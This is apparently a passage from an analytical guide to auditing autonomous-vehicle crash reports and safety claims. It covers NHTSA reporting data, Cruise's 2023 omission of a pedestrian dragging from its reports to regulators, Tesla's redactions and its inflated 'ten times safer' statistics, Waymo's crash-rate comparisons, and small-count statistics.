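A company's count is the number of reportable crashes multiplied by the share it learns about, so differences in that share can hide large differences in safety. Suppose two manufacturers have 100 reportable crashes each. One learns of 80% through telemetry and the other learns of 16% through customers, so they report 80 and 16. If the first company then makes its cars twice as safe, it will still report 40 crashes, two and a half times as many as its rival. It would have to prevent 80% of its crashes to report as few as its rival. A company that improves its telemetry halfway through the year will also appear to become more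 dangerous.

Telemetry also affects which crashes a company learns about. Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist often doesn't set off an airbag, so Tesla's cars may not transmit a report. The order requires companies to report every such crash, but even a company with good telemetry may learn of one only from the driver, the police or the news. A low count of injured pedestrians is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a low count of airbag crashes.

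Counts of late reports have the same bias. NHTSA could see that Tesla was late only because Tesla eventually found the crashes and filed the reports. A manufacturer that never learned of its crashes would have filed nothing, and its record would show no late reports. Comparisons among robotaxi companies are more reliable because NHTSA expects operators of automated driving systems to monitor all their crashes. However, the public files lack the mileage needed to turn these companies' counts into rates.

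### Checks to run on the public files

NHTSA publishes three spreadsheets of crash reports and updates them monthly. One covers automated driving systems, one covers Level 2 systems, and one, labeled "Other", covers crashes where the company did not identify the type of system. Reports from before 16 June 2025 are in a separate archive. A reader should download all of these files, because the charts on NHTSA's website leave out reports in which the type of system is unknown.

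The reporting lag is the number of months between the month of the crash and the month in which the company first submitted the report. The public files omit the day, so a crash on 31 January that a company reports on 1 February has a lag of one month. A lag of two months means that at least four weeks passed. For a robotaxi company that watches its whole fleet, lags of two months or more on serious crashes should be rare and deserve an explanation. For Level 2 systems, the source of the notice also matters, because a long lag is easier to accept if the company learned of the crash from a lawsuit than if its own car sent the data.

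Late reports also make recent months look safer than they were. Analysts can measure this by saving a copy of the file every few months and comparing the crash counts for the same month. If January has 40 crashes in the March copy and 52 in the December copy, nearly a quarter of the crashes known by December were missing in March. A company's claim in March that January was its safest month may prove false once the late reports arrive.

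A reviewer can sort each company's reports by submission month and look for batches of old crashes reported together. Report numbers can also reveal batches. The audit's list includes every number from 9829 to 9835 and ten of the eleven from 9770 to 9780, which suggests that Tesla filed these reports close together. A batch is consistent with a fault that delayed reports until it was repaired. If that is the cause, lags should shorten after the repair, and the crashes reported late should resemble those reported on time. If a company's late reports mostly involved fatal crashes, that would be suspicious but not conclusive, because a violent crash can also destroy the antenna that would have reported it.

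Companies have to file crash reports before they know everything, so fields marked "unknown" are normal in the first version. A reviewer can count the unknowns that remain in the latest version and compare companies with similar equipment. Some entries read "Unknown, see Narrative", which doesn't help when the company has had the narrative redacted, as Tesla nearly always does.

When a company updates a crash report, the report keeps its number and gets a new version number, so a reader can compare the first version with the last. NHTSA expects companies to update about 9% of five-day reports on Level 2 crashes and 4% of those on automated driving systems. If the 9% rate held for every manufacturer, one with 50 Level 2 reports would have less than a 1% chance of having none to update. A manufacturer that updates none may have filed unusually complete first reports, or it may not be reporting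 what it learns later.

A company may revise a crash report because an injury came to light weeks later, or because it found that an alleged injury never happened. If nearly all of one company's revisions reduce the reported severity while its competitors' revisions both raise and reduce it, the overseer should ask that company for the evidence behind its changes. The overseer should also look for reports in which the type of system changes from "Level 2" to "Unknown, see Narrative". NHTSA's charts use only the latest version of each report, so this edit removes the crash from the Level 2 chart.

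## Checking whether a crash report tells the whole event

A company can report a crash on time and still leave out the worst part. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, did this in October 2023. Its lawyers' investigation later became public, so outsiders can follow the omission almost hour by hour.

### What Cruise told officials about the crash

At 9.29 pm on 2 October, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in central San Francisco against a red light. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but ran over her before stopping. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car's software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over, so the car moved off with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived. According to Luu, who published detailed notes on the lawyers'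 report, the car could have continued for 100 feet while looking for a place to stop. It stopped sooner because one wheel was spinning against her leg, which the software misclassified as a failed wheel sensor.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel reconstructed what happened next in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, one of its regulators. At 3.45 am, an engineering director posted on the company's incident channel that the car had driven on after stopping. When a colleague asked whether the woman was under it at the time, he replied that he believed so. More than 100 employees, including some who later briefed officials, had this information before the briefings began that morning.

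Cruise planned to play officials a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". Staff would not point out the dragging, but they expected questions about it and had prepared an answer. The engineering director played the video from his home computer, which had a poor internet connection.

| Audience | What Cruise showed | What Cruise said about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | A 21-second clip that ended just before the Cruise car hit the woman | Nothing; its statement claimed that the car stopped immediately after impact |
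| Mayor's office, 3 October | The full video, with connection problems | Nothing |
| NHTSA, 3 October | The full video, which froze or blacked out at key points, then a complete copy that afternoon | Nothing in the meeting or in the first two written reports |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and Highway Patrol, 3 October | Disputed; they received a complete copy on 13 October | Nothing in the meeting |
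| Public Utilities Commission | Nothing in a phone call on 3 October, then the full video on 19 October | A written summary said that the car pulled out of its lane, but not that the woman was underneath |
| City transit agency, police and fire department, 3 October | The full video, several times, with no connection problems | Nothing until officials asked |

The last meeting went as Cruise had planned. An official saw the car move with the woman underneath and asked about it, and a discussion followed. Two of the four Cruise employees present apparently hadn't known about the dragging and were shocked. Even with a perfect connection, officials could easily have missed it, because the video showed nine camera views at once and the dragging appeared in only one.

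In the NHTSA meeting, someone said that a car should never move while a pedestrian is trapped under it. Witnesses disagree about whether a Cruise employee or an NHTSA official said it first. The remark probably referred to the rescue, but nobody from Cruise added that the car had moved with the pedestrian trapped under it.

Journalists got the least accurate account. Senior communications staff knew by the morning of 3 October that the car had not stayed where it first stopped, but Cruise kept giving out the old statement until 13 October. *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup* (Mathews, 2024) quotes a message from Cruise's head of communications: "We have no obligation to share anything with the press."

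### How the dragging stayed out of the written reports

NHTSA's rules at the time required a report within a day and an update after ten days, with a description of events before, during and after the crash. A paralegal drafted the first report and later told Quinn Emanuel that he hadn't known about the dragging. The deputy general counsel and the communications director approved it. Colleagues changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian" and cut a line about the car being undamaged, but nobody discussed adding the dragging. The deputy general counsel had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly" that morning, according to an employee's notes that Luu reproduces.

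For the ten-day update, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news about the incident, and about the pedestrian in particular. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning he had no news of her condition. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions and wrote that there were no updates. *Forbes* had already reported the dragging, so anyone who compared the update with the news would have seen that it was incomplete. Cruise finally described the dragging in its 30-day report, after GM pressed for a fuller account and the chief legal officer intervened.

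Some Cruise staff told Quinn Emanuel that they thought the narrative only had to describe the collision. The employee who had set up Cruise's NHTSA reporting disagreed, but was on holiday when the crash happened. The law firm also rejected the narrow reading, because the instructions explicitly ask for "post-crash details".

### The suspension and the penalties

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to run cars without drivers, saying the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The same day, Cruise published a blog post claiming it had shared the full video with the DMV, the Public Utilities Commission and NHTSA "shortly after the incident". This was true for NHTSA, but the DMV received the video 11 days after the crash and the commission received it after 17 days.

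Cruise took its whole US fleet off the road and recalled the software in 950 cars. Its chief executive resigned, and GM laid off nearly a quarter of Cruise's staff. Mathews reports that Cruise paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million and offered the Public Utilities Commission $112,500 to settle its case. Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution* reports that Cruise also agreed in September 2024 to pay NHTSA $1.5 million.

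The criminal case ended in November 2024 with a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but drop it if the company meets certain terms. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California), Cruise had to pay a $500,000 fine, cooperate with government investigations, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it annually for three years. Prosecutors explained their leniency partly by Cruise's cooperation. The company had published the findings of its internal investigation and handed over some documents that it could have withheld as legally privileged, whereas lawyers usually advise against such disclosures after a data breach.

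### Comparing the law firm's account with the admission

The law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded in January 2024 that the evidence so far did "not establish" that anyone at Cruise had set out to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation. These statements conflict less than they seem to, but someone who read only the firm's report would have judged Cruise too favorably.

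The law firm had excellent access to one side, collecting more than 205,000 documents and interviewing 88 current and former employees and contractors. But its clients were Cruise and GM, it interviewed no regulators, and it called its findings provisional. It also missed some witnesses. Cruise had laid off two remote operators before the firm asked to speak to them, and neither gave an interview. Another, who was on duty that night, told Mathews that nobody from Cruise had ever been in touch.

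Both accounts support the claim that the video link failed. Prosecutors accept that technical difficulties kept NHTSA from seeing the dragging during the meeting. Those difficulties don't explain why the written report left out the dragging, since the report didn't depend on an internet connection.

The evidence for poor leadership and hostility to regulators comes mainly from Quinn Emanuel. A law firm's criticism of its own client usually deserves more trust than its praise, but that is less true here because Cruise had new senior managers by then, who had little to lose if the old ones were blamed. The internal messages are better evidence than the firm's conclusions. On the night of the crash, one executive wrote "we are under siege", and the discussion turned almost entirely to proving that the Nissan had hit the woman first. Two former employees also told Mathews that senior leaders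 had resisted working with the city's police and regulators.

Cruise's intent is harder to judge. In its favour, it sent NHTSA the complete video at 1.40 pm on 3 October, 57 minutes before it filed the false report. A company trying to hide the dragging is unlikely to have done that. After the morning's NHTSA meeting, one of its lawyers had written that the agency would probably have questions once it saw the rest of the video. But an employee wrote of the DMV meeting that "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask". In another message, someone wrote that no regulator had "really clued in" to the car's second movement. The messages suggest that staff were willing to answer questions but relieved when regulators didn't ask them.

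The admission establishes that the written report to NHTSA was false and that Cruise, as a company, takes responsibility for the intent behind it. It doesn't establish what any particular employee was thinking, and no court tested the evidence. It also doesn't settle the dispute with the DMV, whose officials believe they never saw the full video. Cruise staff mostly recall playing it, and a forensic review of Cruise's systems couldn't determine which video they had shown. The claim that Cruise deliberately concealed the dragging from the DMV therefore rests on weaker evidence than the claim about the NHTSA report.

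### Narratives that the public cannot read

Tesla wrote a narrative for each robotaxi crash but had NHTSA withhold it from the public as confidential business information. Only the narrative gives the order of events. The other two fields that companies can claim as confidential are the software version, which shows whether a crash came before or after a fix, and the operating conditions, which show whether the company let the system run where it shouldn't have.

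These exceptions date from the original order. According to Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS* (2021), a company must make the claim when it files the report, and only if the claim is "appropriate and supported". That wording implies that the company decides for each crash whether to make the claim. In 2026 NHTSA considered 14 public comments on the order, including Consumer Reports' objection to secret narratives, and left the order unchanged.

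NHTSA can read every report in full, but its *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) estimates that three-quarters of them will take only 15 minutes each to review. Journalists and researchers may spend days on a single crash, so they can catch what a quick review misses, but only if they have the narrative.

Until May 2026 Tesla was the only operator of automated vehicles to redact every narrative. Waymo, Zoox and the others published theirs. Tesla argued that rivals could use the information to judge its progress and that it would "suffer financial harm". Then it refiled its reports without the confidentiality claim. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reproduces the substance of all 17 narratives, which cover July 2025 to March 2026. All the cars had a safety monitor on board. Sorted by what Tesla described, they fall into these groups:

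| What happened | Crashes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Another road user hit the Tesla | 8 | A pickup drove into the back of it at a stop sign; a city bus sideswiped it |
| The automated system hit an object or a parked vehicle | 5 | A metal chain across a car park entrance; a wooden pole, while reversing |
| A remote human operator hit an object | 2 | A metal fence at 8 mph; a construction barricade at 9 mph |
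| Other | 2 | A dog ran into the road; a punctured tyre hit a kerb |

In six of the eight crashes in the top row, the Tesla was stationary. By redacting the reports, Tesla had therefore hidden evidence in its own favour for most of a year, while critics had little information beyond the number of crashes. Electrek, which had repeatedly criticised the redactions, acknowledged that many of the crashes were not Tesla's fault.

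The narratives also contained details that Tesla had reason to keep quiet. In both crashes under remote control, the safety monitor had asked for help because the car was stuck or needed directions, and the remote operator then drove it into something. One of these crashes caused a minor injury. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* points out that remote staff at other companies typically advise the software and don't drive the car.

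Tesla redacted every narrative, so an outsider could infer almost nothing about a crash from the fact that its narrative was redacted. Redaction would be more informative at a company that published most of its narratives and withheld a few. Even now, the 17 accounts are only Tesla's version of events. The Cruise case is a reason to check them against police reports or video where these exist, especially when Tesla blames another driver.

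### Two stationary Teslas and the Cybercab

Tesla didn't extend the new openness to crash reports on Level 2 driver assistance. According to Lambert, it still redacts the narrative in 99.9% of them, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. Some Tesla narratives may contain trade secrets, but the other companies' openness makes it hard to believe that nearly all do.

The two fatal crashes of October 2025, in which Teslas had stopped in live freeway lanes, show what the public loses through redaction. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* explains how journalists linked the Florida crash to one of Tesla's redacted reports. The public file still gives the city, month, vehicle and time of the crash in universal time. In local time, the crash was within minutes of the time police had given, and the model and fatal outcome also matched. The match is convincing,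 but Tesla hasn't confirmed it and, according to Gizmodo's *Another Tesla on Autopilot Stopped on Freeway, Driver Died*, didn't respond to questions about the two crashes.

The Florida Highway Patrol had said that it didn't know why the car was stationary. Tesla's report indicates that the company holds data from the car, which may show the reason. The car may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, a problem known as phantom braking that Tesla drivers have reported for years. But TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* points out that the drivers may have fallen ill or asleep, in which case the system may have stopped the cars because nobody was responding. The public file doesn't favor either explanation, so it would be wrong to count these deaths as proof of a defect or dismiss them as medical emergencies. According to *Tesla Autopilot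 or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026), the same investigation had linked three more fatal crashes to redacted reports by November 2026.

Tesla claimed even more confidentiality for its answers about the Cybercab, its robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. American carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and in September 2026 NHTSA ordered Tesla to explain under oath how it had certified the Cybercab. One of the 21 questions concerned a standard that requires a foot control for the brakes. Rivers reports that Tesla's public reply was a single sentence claiming that the entire file was confidential. NHTSA has the answers, so it can continue its own oversight. Parts of the answers may well describe secret engineering, but it is hard to see how every line could. Anyone who looks inside a Cybercab can see that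 it has no brake pedal, and Tesla's legal argument for why that is allowed needn't reveal how the car works.

### Four questions to ask about a single report

1. **What happened between first contact and the car's final stop?** Ask for both positions and the distance between them. A Cruise engineer noticed that outsiders could work out the dragging by comparing the company's own video of the moments before impact with a clip on social media that showed where the car ended up. If the car moved after first contact, the narrative should explain why and say whether anyone was underneath or in its way.

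2. **Who was in control at each moment?** Because of the order's 30-second window, a system can count as engaged even if a person was driving at the time of the crash. The data fields may not help. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* describes a crash in May 2026 as the first that Tesla had coded as remotely operated. Anyone searching that field for remote driving would have missed the two earlier cases. An overseer should ask for a log of every handover between the software, the safety monitor and remote staff. It should also ask how often remote staff take over without a crash, because three crashes mean little without that number.

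3. **What video exists, and which part of it has the overseer seen?** Within 11 days, Cruise had at least seven versions of its footage, the shortest three seconds long and the longest nine minutes. The nine-minute version, which it showed the DMV on 13 October, lacked the low front cameras that most clearly showed the impact and the car's second movement. An overseer should therefore ask for the original files from every camera, from before the crash until the car's final stop. If a video freezes during a meeting, the company should describe the missing part aloud and send a copy the same day.

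4. **What did the company leave blank, redact or contradict?** These call for different follow-up. A blank may mean that the company doesn't know yet, so the overseer can ask when it will. For a redaction, it can ask which words are secret and request the rest. Contradictions are easy to miss unless someone reads the narrative beside the data fields. In a report on a crash in Austin in June 2026, Tesla's narrative has its car coming to a stop before another vehicle reversed into it, but the field for the Tesla's movement before the crash reads "Backing". One of the two must be wrong or incomplete, and the car's log of speed and gear should settle which.

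## Checking a claimed crash rate

A company can report every crash in full and still publish a misleading crash rate. A safety claim usually compares two rates of crashes per mile, and whoever makes the claim chooses which crashes to count, which miles to include, and whose record to use for comparison.

Suppose a fleet has 20 crashes in 10 million miles, or two per million. If the operator counts only the five crashes that set off an airbag, the rate falls to 0.5. If it then excludes 6 million highway miles, where one of those five crashes happened, the rate rises to 1.0. All three rates are correct. The choice of comparison also matters, because 0.5 looks excellent beside a rate of 1.5 for all local drivers but poor beside 0.3 for drivers of new cars.

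### Tesla's claim to be ten times safer

In July 2025 Tesla's finance chief told investors that a car using Full Self-Driving was ten times safer. The chair of the board repeated the claim in November at the meeting where shareholders approved a pay package worth up to $1 trillion for Elon Musk. In May 2026 Reuters examined the statistics with 11 traffic-safety researchers, and ten of them called the statistics misleading marketing.

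The largest error is that Tesla compared different kinds of crashes. It counted crashes in its own cars in which an airbag deployed, but for other cars it used federal data on crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. The federal data identify airbag crashes, and Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan, used them to redo the comparison for Reuters. He found that Teslas using driver assistance travelled about three times as far between airbag crashes as other cars, not ten times. Two other researchers checked his calculation. Benedetti added that this doesn't mean the system is three times safer, because the comparison still has other flaws.

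On its website, Tesla argues that the tow-away data come closest in severity to what it calls major collisions, since most police-reported crashes involve only property damage and the federal fatality data cover only fatal crashes. This explains why Tesla chose that database, but not why it used every crash in it. Tesla also had no direct US figure for minor collisions, so it multiplied the US rate for major ones by the ratio of minor to major collisions among its own manually driven cars. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* advertises "7x fewer major and minor collisions", but the minor figure adds no independent support because it repeats the error in the major one.

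The mismatch is beyond dispute because Tesla describes its method openly. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two US senators suggest that Tesla may have chosen the misleading figure intentionally, since a better one was available. They infer intent from the fact that Tesla had a choice, which is the weakest grade of evidence.

Teslas are 4.1 years old on average, while US vehicles are 12.8. Nearly all manufacturers now fit automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warnings, so a new car of any make should beat the national average. Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in *New Tesla FSD safety data* (2025) that age doesn't explain the whole difference. Tesla publishes separate figures for its pre-2014 cars, which are about as old as the average US car and lack these features. Koopman reports that they travelled 776,000 miles between major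 collisions off the highway, against 505,000 in Tesla's figure for the average US car. A Tesla with none of the relevant technology therefore already looks 1.5 times safer. Its drivers may be more careful or live in safer places, Tesla may miss some of its own crashes, or the mismatched definitions may account for the gap.

Tesla attributes a crash to Full Self-Driving only if the system was on at impact or within the previous five seconds, while the General Order uses 30 seconds. Tesla justifies the shorter window by saying that drivers need about five seconds to recognise a hazard and take over. Koopman replies that a surprised driver can take much longer. Tesla already has to report serious crashes in which the system was last on between five and 30 seconds before impact, so it could easily publish the rate using both windows.

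**Highway miles.** Tesla's original claim combined miles driven on Full Self-Driving and Autopilot. Tesla intends Autopilot for highways, where crashes are rarer per mile. It dropped Autopilot from the figures in November 2025, and its claim fell to seven times safer. That month it also published a more detailed safety report, a few weeks after Waymo's co-chief executive called on companies to release more data (O'Kane, 2025, *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*). *Article 39*, Tesla's evidence dashboard supporting its application for EU approval, shows that even without Autopilot, 63% of Full Self-Driving's 2025 miles in North America were on highways, against 46% for manually driven Teslas with modern safety features. In Tesla's US baseline, major collisions are roughly three times as common per mile off the highway. At that ratio, the difference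 in roads would make the system look only about 1.2 times safer, so this flaw matters less than the choice of which crashes to count.

A person must supervise Full Self-Driving at all times and can switch it off when traffic gets difficult. Tesla is therefore comparing average drivers with drivers who have software to help them, on stretches of road where they chose to use it. Its statistics also count a journey as safe when the driver takes over in time to prevent a crash. Former Tesla employees who labelled video for training told Reuters of clips in which drivers took over at the last second because the system had failed to recognise pedestrians in a crosswalk.

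This matters most when someone uses the figure to justify less supervision. At the November 2025 meeting, Musk said that Tesla would look closely at its safety statistics and then, within a month or two, let people text while the car drove. Six months later, Tesla hadn't allowed it. A crash rate for attentive drivers can't support a decision to let drivers text, however large the sample.

### How the choices multiply

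Suppose a driver assistance system has no effect on safety. Cars using it have one airbag crash every 3 million miles, and so do similar new cars without it on the same roads. The table adds the questionable choices one at a time. All the numbers are invented except the factor of about three for tow-away crashes and the factor of 1.2 for highway driving.

| Choice | System: miles per crash | Comparison: miles per crash | Apparent advantage |
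|---|---|---|---|
| Like with like | 3.0 million | 3.0 million | 1.0 |
| Use a five-second window, which drops one crash in ten | 3.3 million | 3.0 million | 1.1 |
| Compare with drivers who use highways less and crash 1.2 times as often | 3.3 million | 2.5 million | 1.3 |
| Compare with cars of all ages, which crash 1.5 times as often | 3.3 million | 1.7 million | 2.0 |
| Count tow-away crashes for the comparison group, three times as common | 3.3 million | 0.56 million | 6.0 |

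A useless system now appears six times safer, although three of the four choices have only a modest effect alone. Real factors may overlap, so multiplying them gives a rough answer. The table also doesn't show how safe the software is by itself. If supervising drivers prevent nine out of ten of its crashes, the software alone would crash once every 300,000 miles.

Full Self-Driving may still have a benefit. The fairest figures available compare Teslas using it with Teslas that people drive themselves, which Tesla also considers the most direct comparison. Koopman calculates from Tesla's report that the advantage on highways then shrinks to about 1.8 times. The Article 39 dashboard shows 40% to 69% fewer major collisions, depending on the type of road, which is an advantage of 1.7 to 3.2 times. But Tesla acknowledges there that it can't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or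 the difficulty of the situation, and that the results are associations, not proof of cause. Koopman thinks a proper comparison could still find that the system makes driving more dangerous.

### What Tesla gave European regulators

Tesla also used its headline safety statistics to persuade regulators. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) draws on correspondence obtained through public records requests. In November 2024, Tesla sent the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, a link to its safety report and claimed that more use of Full Self-Driving "leads to safer roads". After RDW approved the system in April 2026, a Tesla policy manager asked Swedish regulators for similar approval. He claimed in his slides that Teslas using the system travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average US driver, and that it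 could have saved 32,000 lives. To calculate the number of lives saved, Tesla assumed that its cars would replace every vehicle in the US, including freight trucks and motorcycles, and that each would be seven times safer than the one it replaced.

Tesla didn't respond to Reuters' questions in May, June or August 2026, so its website is the nearest thing to a reply. The regulators did answer. RDW said it doesn't rely on "marketing claims or external statistics" and carries out its own tests. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* adds that the agency checked both Tesla's data and the process for collecting them. A Swedish official said his agency looks "beyond headline figures".

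The inflated figures may not have decided the Dutch approval. RDW concluded that the system, which Tesla now calls Tesla Assisted Driving, is at least as safe as other driver assistance systems, a much weaker claim than Tesla's. Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* also reports that Norway's road agency reviewed the Dutch data and told drivers that Tesla claims more safety in its published statistics than those data document. Outsiders can't confirm this, because the regulators treat the data as trade secrets. In Greece, a regulator who wanted to approve the system cited data from "the other side of the Atlantic", and the transport ministry wouldn't say whether they were Tesla's. The EU-wide vote, once expected in October, may now take place on 15 December, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026).

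### Waymo's comparison

Waymo's robotaxis have no human driver on board, so its crash rates measure the automated system directly. Its latest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and gives these rates per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
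|---|---|---|---|
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The human rates come from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas and on the same kinds of road, excluding freeways. Waymo weights these rates towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and compares its airbag crashes with those of human drivers. It publishes its methods in peer-reviewed journals and lists the General Order report number of every crash it uses, so that a sceptic can recount them.

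An outsider can also test how much each choice changes the result. Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to 74%. By contrast, correcting one choice in Tesla's claim reduced its claimed advantage from a factor of ten to a factor of three.

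The advantage also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. A city deciding where to allow robotaxis would learn more from these figures than from the average.

Waymo's method has weaknesses too. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Waymo describes no adjustment for vehicle age, so comparing its new cars with older ones makes them look somewhat safer, as it does for Tesla's. If older cars crashed 1.5 times as often as new ones, as in the invented example, Waymo's cars would still have about 73% fewer airbag crashes after adjusting for age.

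Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data don't count untouched vehicles either. This keeps the comparison consistent but excludes any of these crashes that the robotaxi caused. An overseer should ask for a separate list of the excluded crashes.

The count of serious injuries has a less obvious gap. Waymo requests the police report only if its own crash report describes the injury as serious or fatal, and counts the crash only if the police agree. A human driver's crash is counted based on the police classification alone. If Waymo recorded an injury as minor and the police called it serious, the crash would be left out of Waymo's count, but the same crash by a human driver would be included. Waymo's total is about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58, so missing three cases would lower its reduction in serious crashes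 from 95% to 90%.

In June 2025, Waymo (2025) refocused its website on the most severe outcomes. It had a good reason, since police records of minor crashes by human drivers are very incomplete. Waymo still offers the figures for milder crashes as a download, and anyone assessing the company should check them as well as the web page.

Above all, Waymo supplies both the crash reports and the mileage behind its crash rate. Its staff also conduct much of the research, and peer reviewers can find a bad method more easily than a missing crash. NHTSA can investigate missing crashes, and Waymo uses public police reports to confirm serious injuries, but no public source confirms its mileage.

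### When severe crashes are few

Crashes happen partly by chance, so a small count is an unreliable guide to the long-run rate. A fleet that averages three serious crashes over some distance could easily have one or six. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range produced by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. For an observed count of three, the interval runs from about 0.6 to 8.8. Waymo's advantage in serious crashes, estimated at 95%, could therefore plausibly be anything from 85% to 99%, even if every input is correct.

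With larger counts, the interval is roughly the count plus or minus twice its square root. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives Tesla's North American total as 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles. Twice the square root of 830 is 58, so chance could move that rate by only about 7% either way. Tesla has far more data than Waymo, but more data would not correct a comparison between rates that count different kinds of crash.

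If there have been no crashes, the observed rate is zero, and the "rule of three" gives a more sensible upper limit on the true rate. When the expected number of crashes is *m*, the probability of seeing none is e^(−*m*), which falls to 5% when *m* is about three. After *n* miles without a crash, one can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n* crashes per mile.

Waymo has had no serious-injury crashes in three of its five areas, and its website shows a 100% reduction for each. The rule of three separates them:

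| Area | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Upper limit for Waymo, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles, Waymo's cars almost certainly have a much lower rate of serious crashes than human drivers. In Austin they probably do, but the margin is thin. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had a 15% chance of covering the same distance without a serious crash, so Waymo's perfect record there proves little by itself. Waymo would need nearly 14 million miles there without a serious crash to bring the upper confidence limit on its crash rate below the human rate. Waymo publishes confidence intervals beside its percentages, and a reader should look at those first.

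Tesla's early European results show the problem with calculating a safety multiple from zero collisions. According to EVANNEX, a seller of Tesla accessories, cars using Full Self-Driving covered 41.9 million highway kilometres between April and July 2026 without a collision. Manually driven Teslas had 88 collisions in 429.3 million kilometres. At that rate, the first group would have had about 8.6 collisions. The published claim was "8.5 times safer", which is close to the result of assuming a single collision. The rule of three supports a claim of at least 2.9 times, before allowing for the easier conditions in which people may choose to use the system. For all roads together, EVwire reports that Tesla's European advantage fell from 5.2 to 4.1 times as the distance grew from 65 million to 102 million kilometres. Early ratios based on few collisions often move this much, so the fall need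 not mean that the cars became less safe.

The zero on the Article 39 dashboard is weaker evidence of safety. Tesla's engineers drove 793,000 miles in eight European countries with no collisions "due to" the system's performance. Even at Tesla's average US rate off the highway, one major collision every 505,000 miles, the cars would have had about a 21% chance of finishing the tests without one. The phrase "due to" also means that somebody at Tesla decided which collisions to blame on the system, so the overseer should ask how many there were in total.

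### The missing mileage

Outsiders could check more of these claims if companies had to report their mileage along with their crashes. NHTSA said in May 2026 that adding fleet mileage would change the focus of its crash-reporting programme and increase the burden on companies. It can ask for mileage when it investigates a defect, but the public has only crash counts from the government and mileage from companies' own announcements.

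Tesla's critics also struggle to separate a change in safety from a change in where the cars are driven. In the blog post *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the analyst Motorhead (2026) counts 950 airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in the first nine months of 2026, well over twice as many as a year earlier. Motorhead argues that crashes have grown faster than miles, so safety has deteriorated, while Tesla now claims nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. But the post also notes that the share of miles off the highway rose from 36% to 42% in Tesla's reports. If crashes are three times as frequent per mile off the highway, that shift alone would raise the overall rate by about 7% with no change in the system. To find out how much of the deterioration remains after accounting for this shift, an analyst needs miles for each type of road, and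 only Tesla has them.

In their June 2026 letter, Senators Markey and Blumenthal urged NHTSA to require disclosure of mileage, fleet size, road type and the method behind any public safety claim. They also asked whether the agency had ever evaluated Tesla's claims to be seven or ten times safer. Reuters had earlier asked NHTSA about those claims, and the agency referred the questions to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising. The FTC declined to comment.

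In the early years of robotaxi testing, California required companies with test permits to report their miles and disengagements to the Department of Motor Vehicles each year. A disengagement was when the system gave up control or the test driver took over for safety. Journalists ranked companies by miles per disengagement, but the companies decided which takeovers had been necessary for safety. A company could replay each takeover in a simulator and leave out those where it judged that the software would have handled the situation, while a more cautious rival reported them all and looked worse. Testing on empty roads also improved the ratio. So did telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, which made the tests more dangerous.

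Tesla tracks a similar number internally. Former employees told Reuters that two large screens in its Utah office showed the miles between driver interventions, and one recalled the figure going up and down "like the stock market" without consistently improving.

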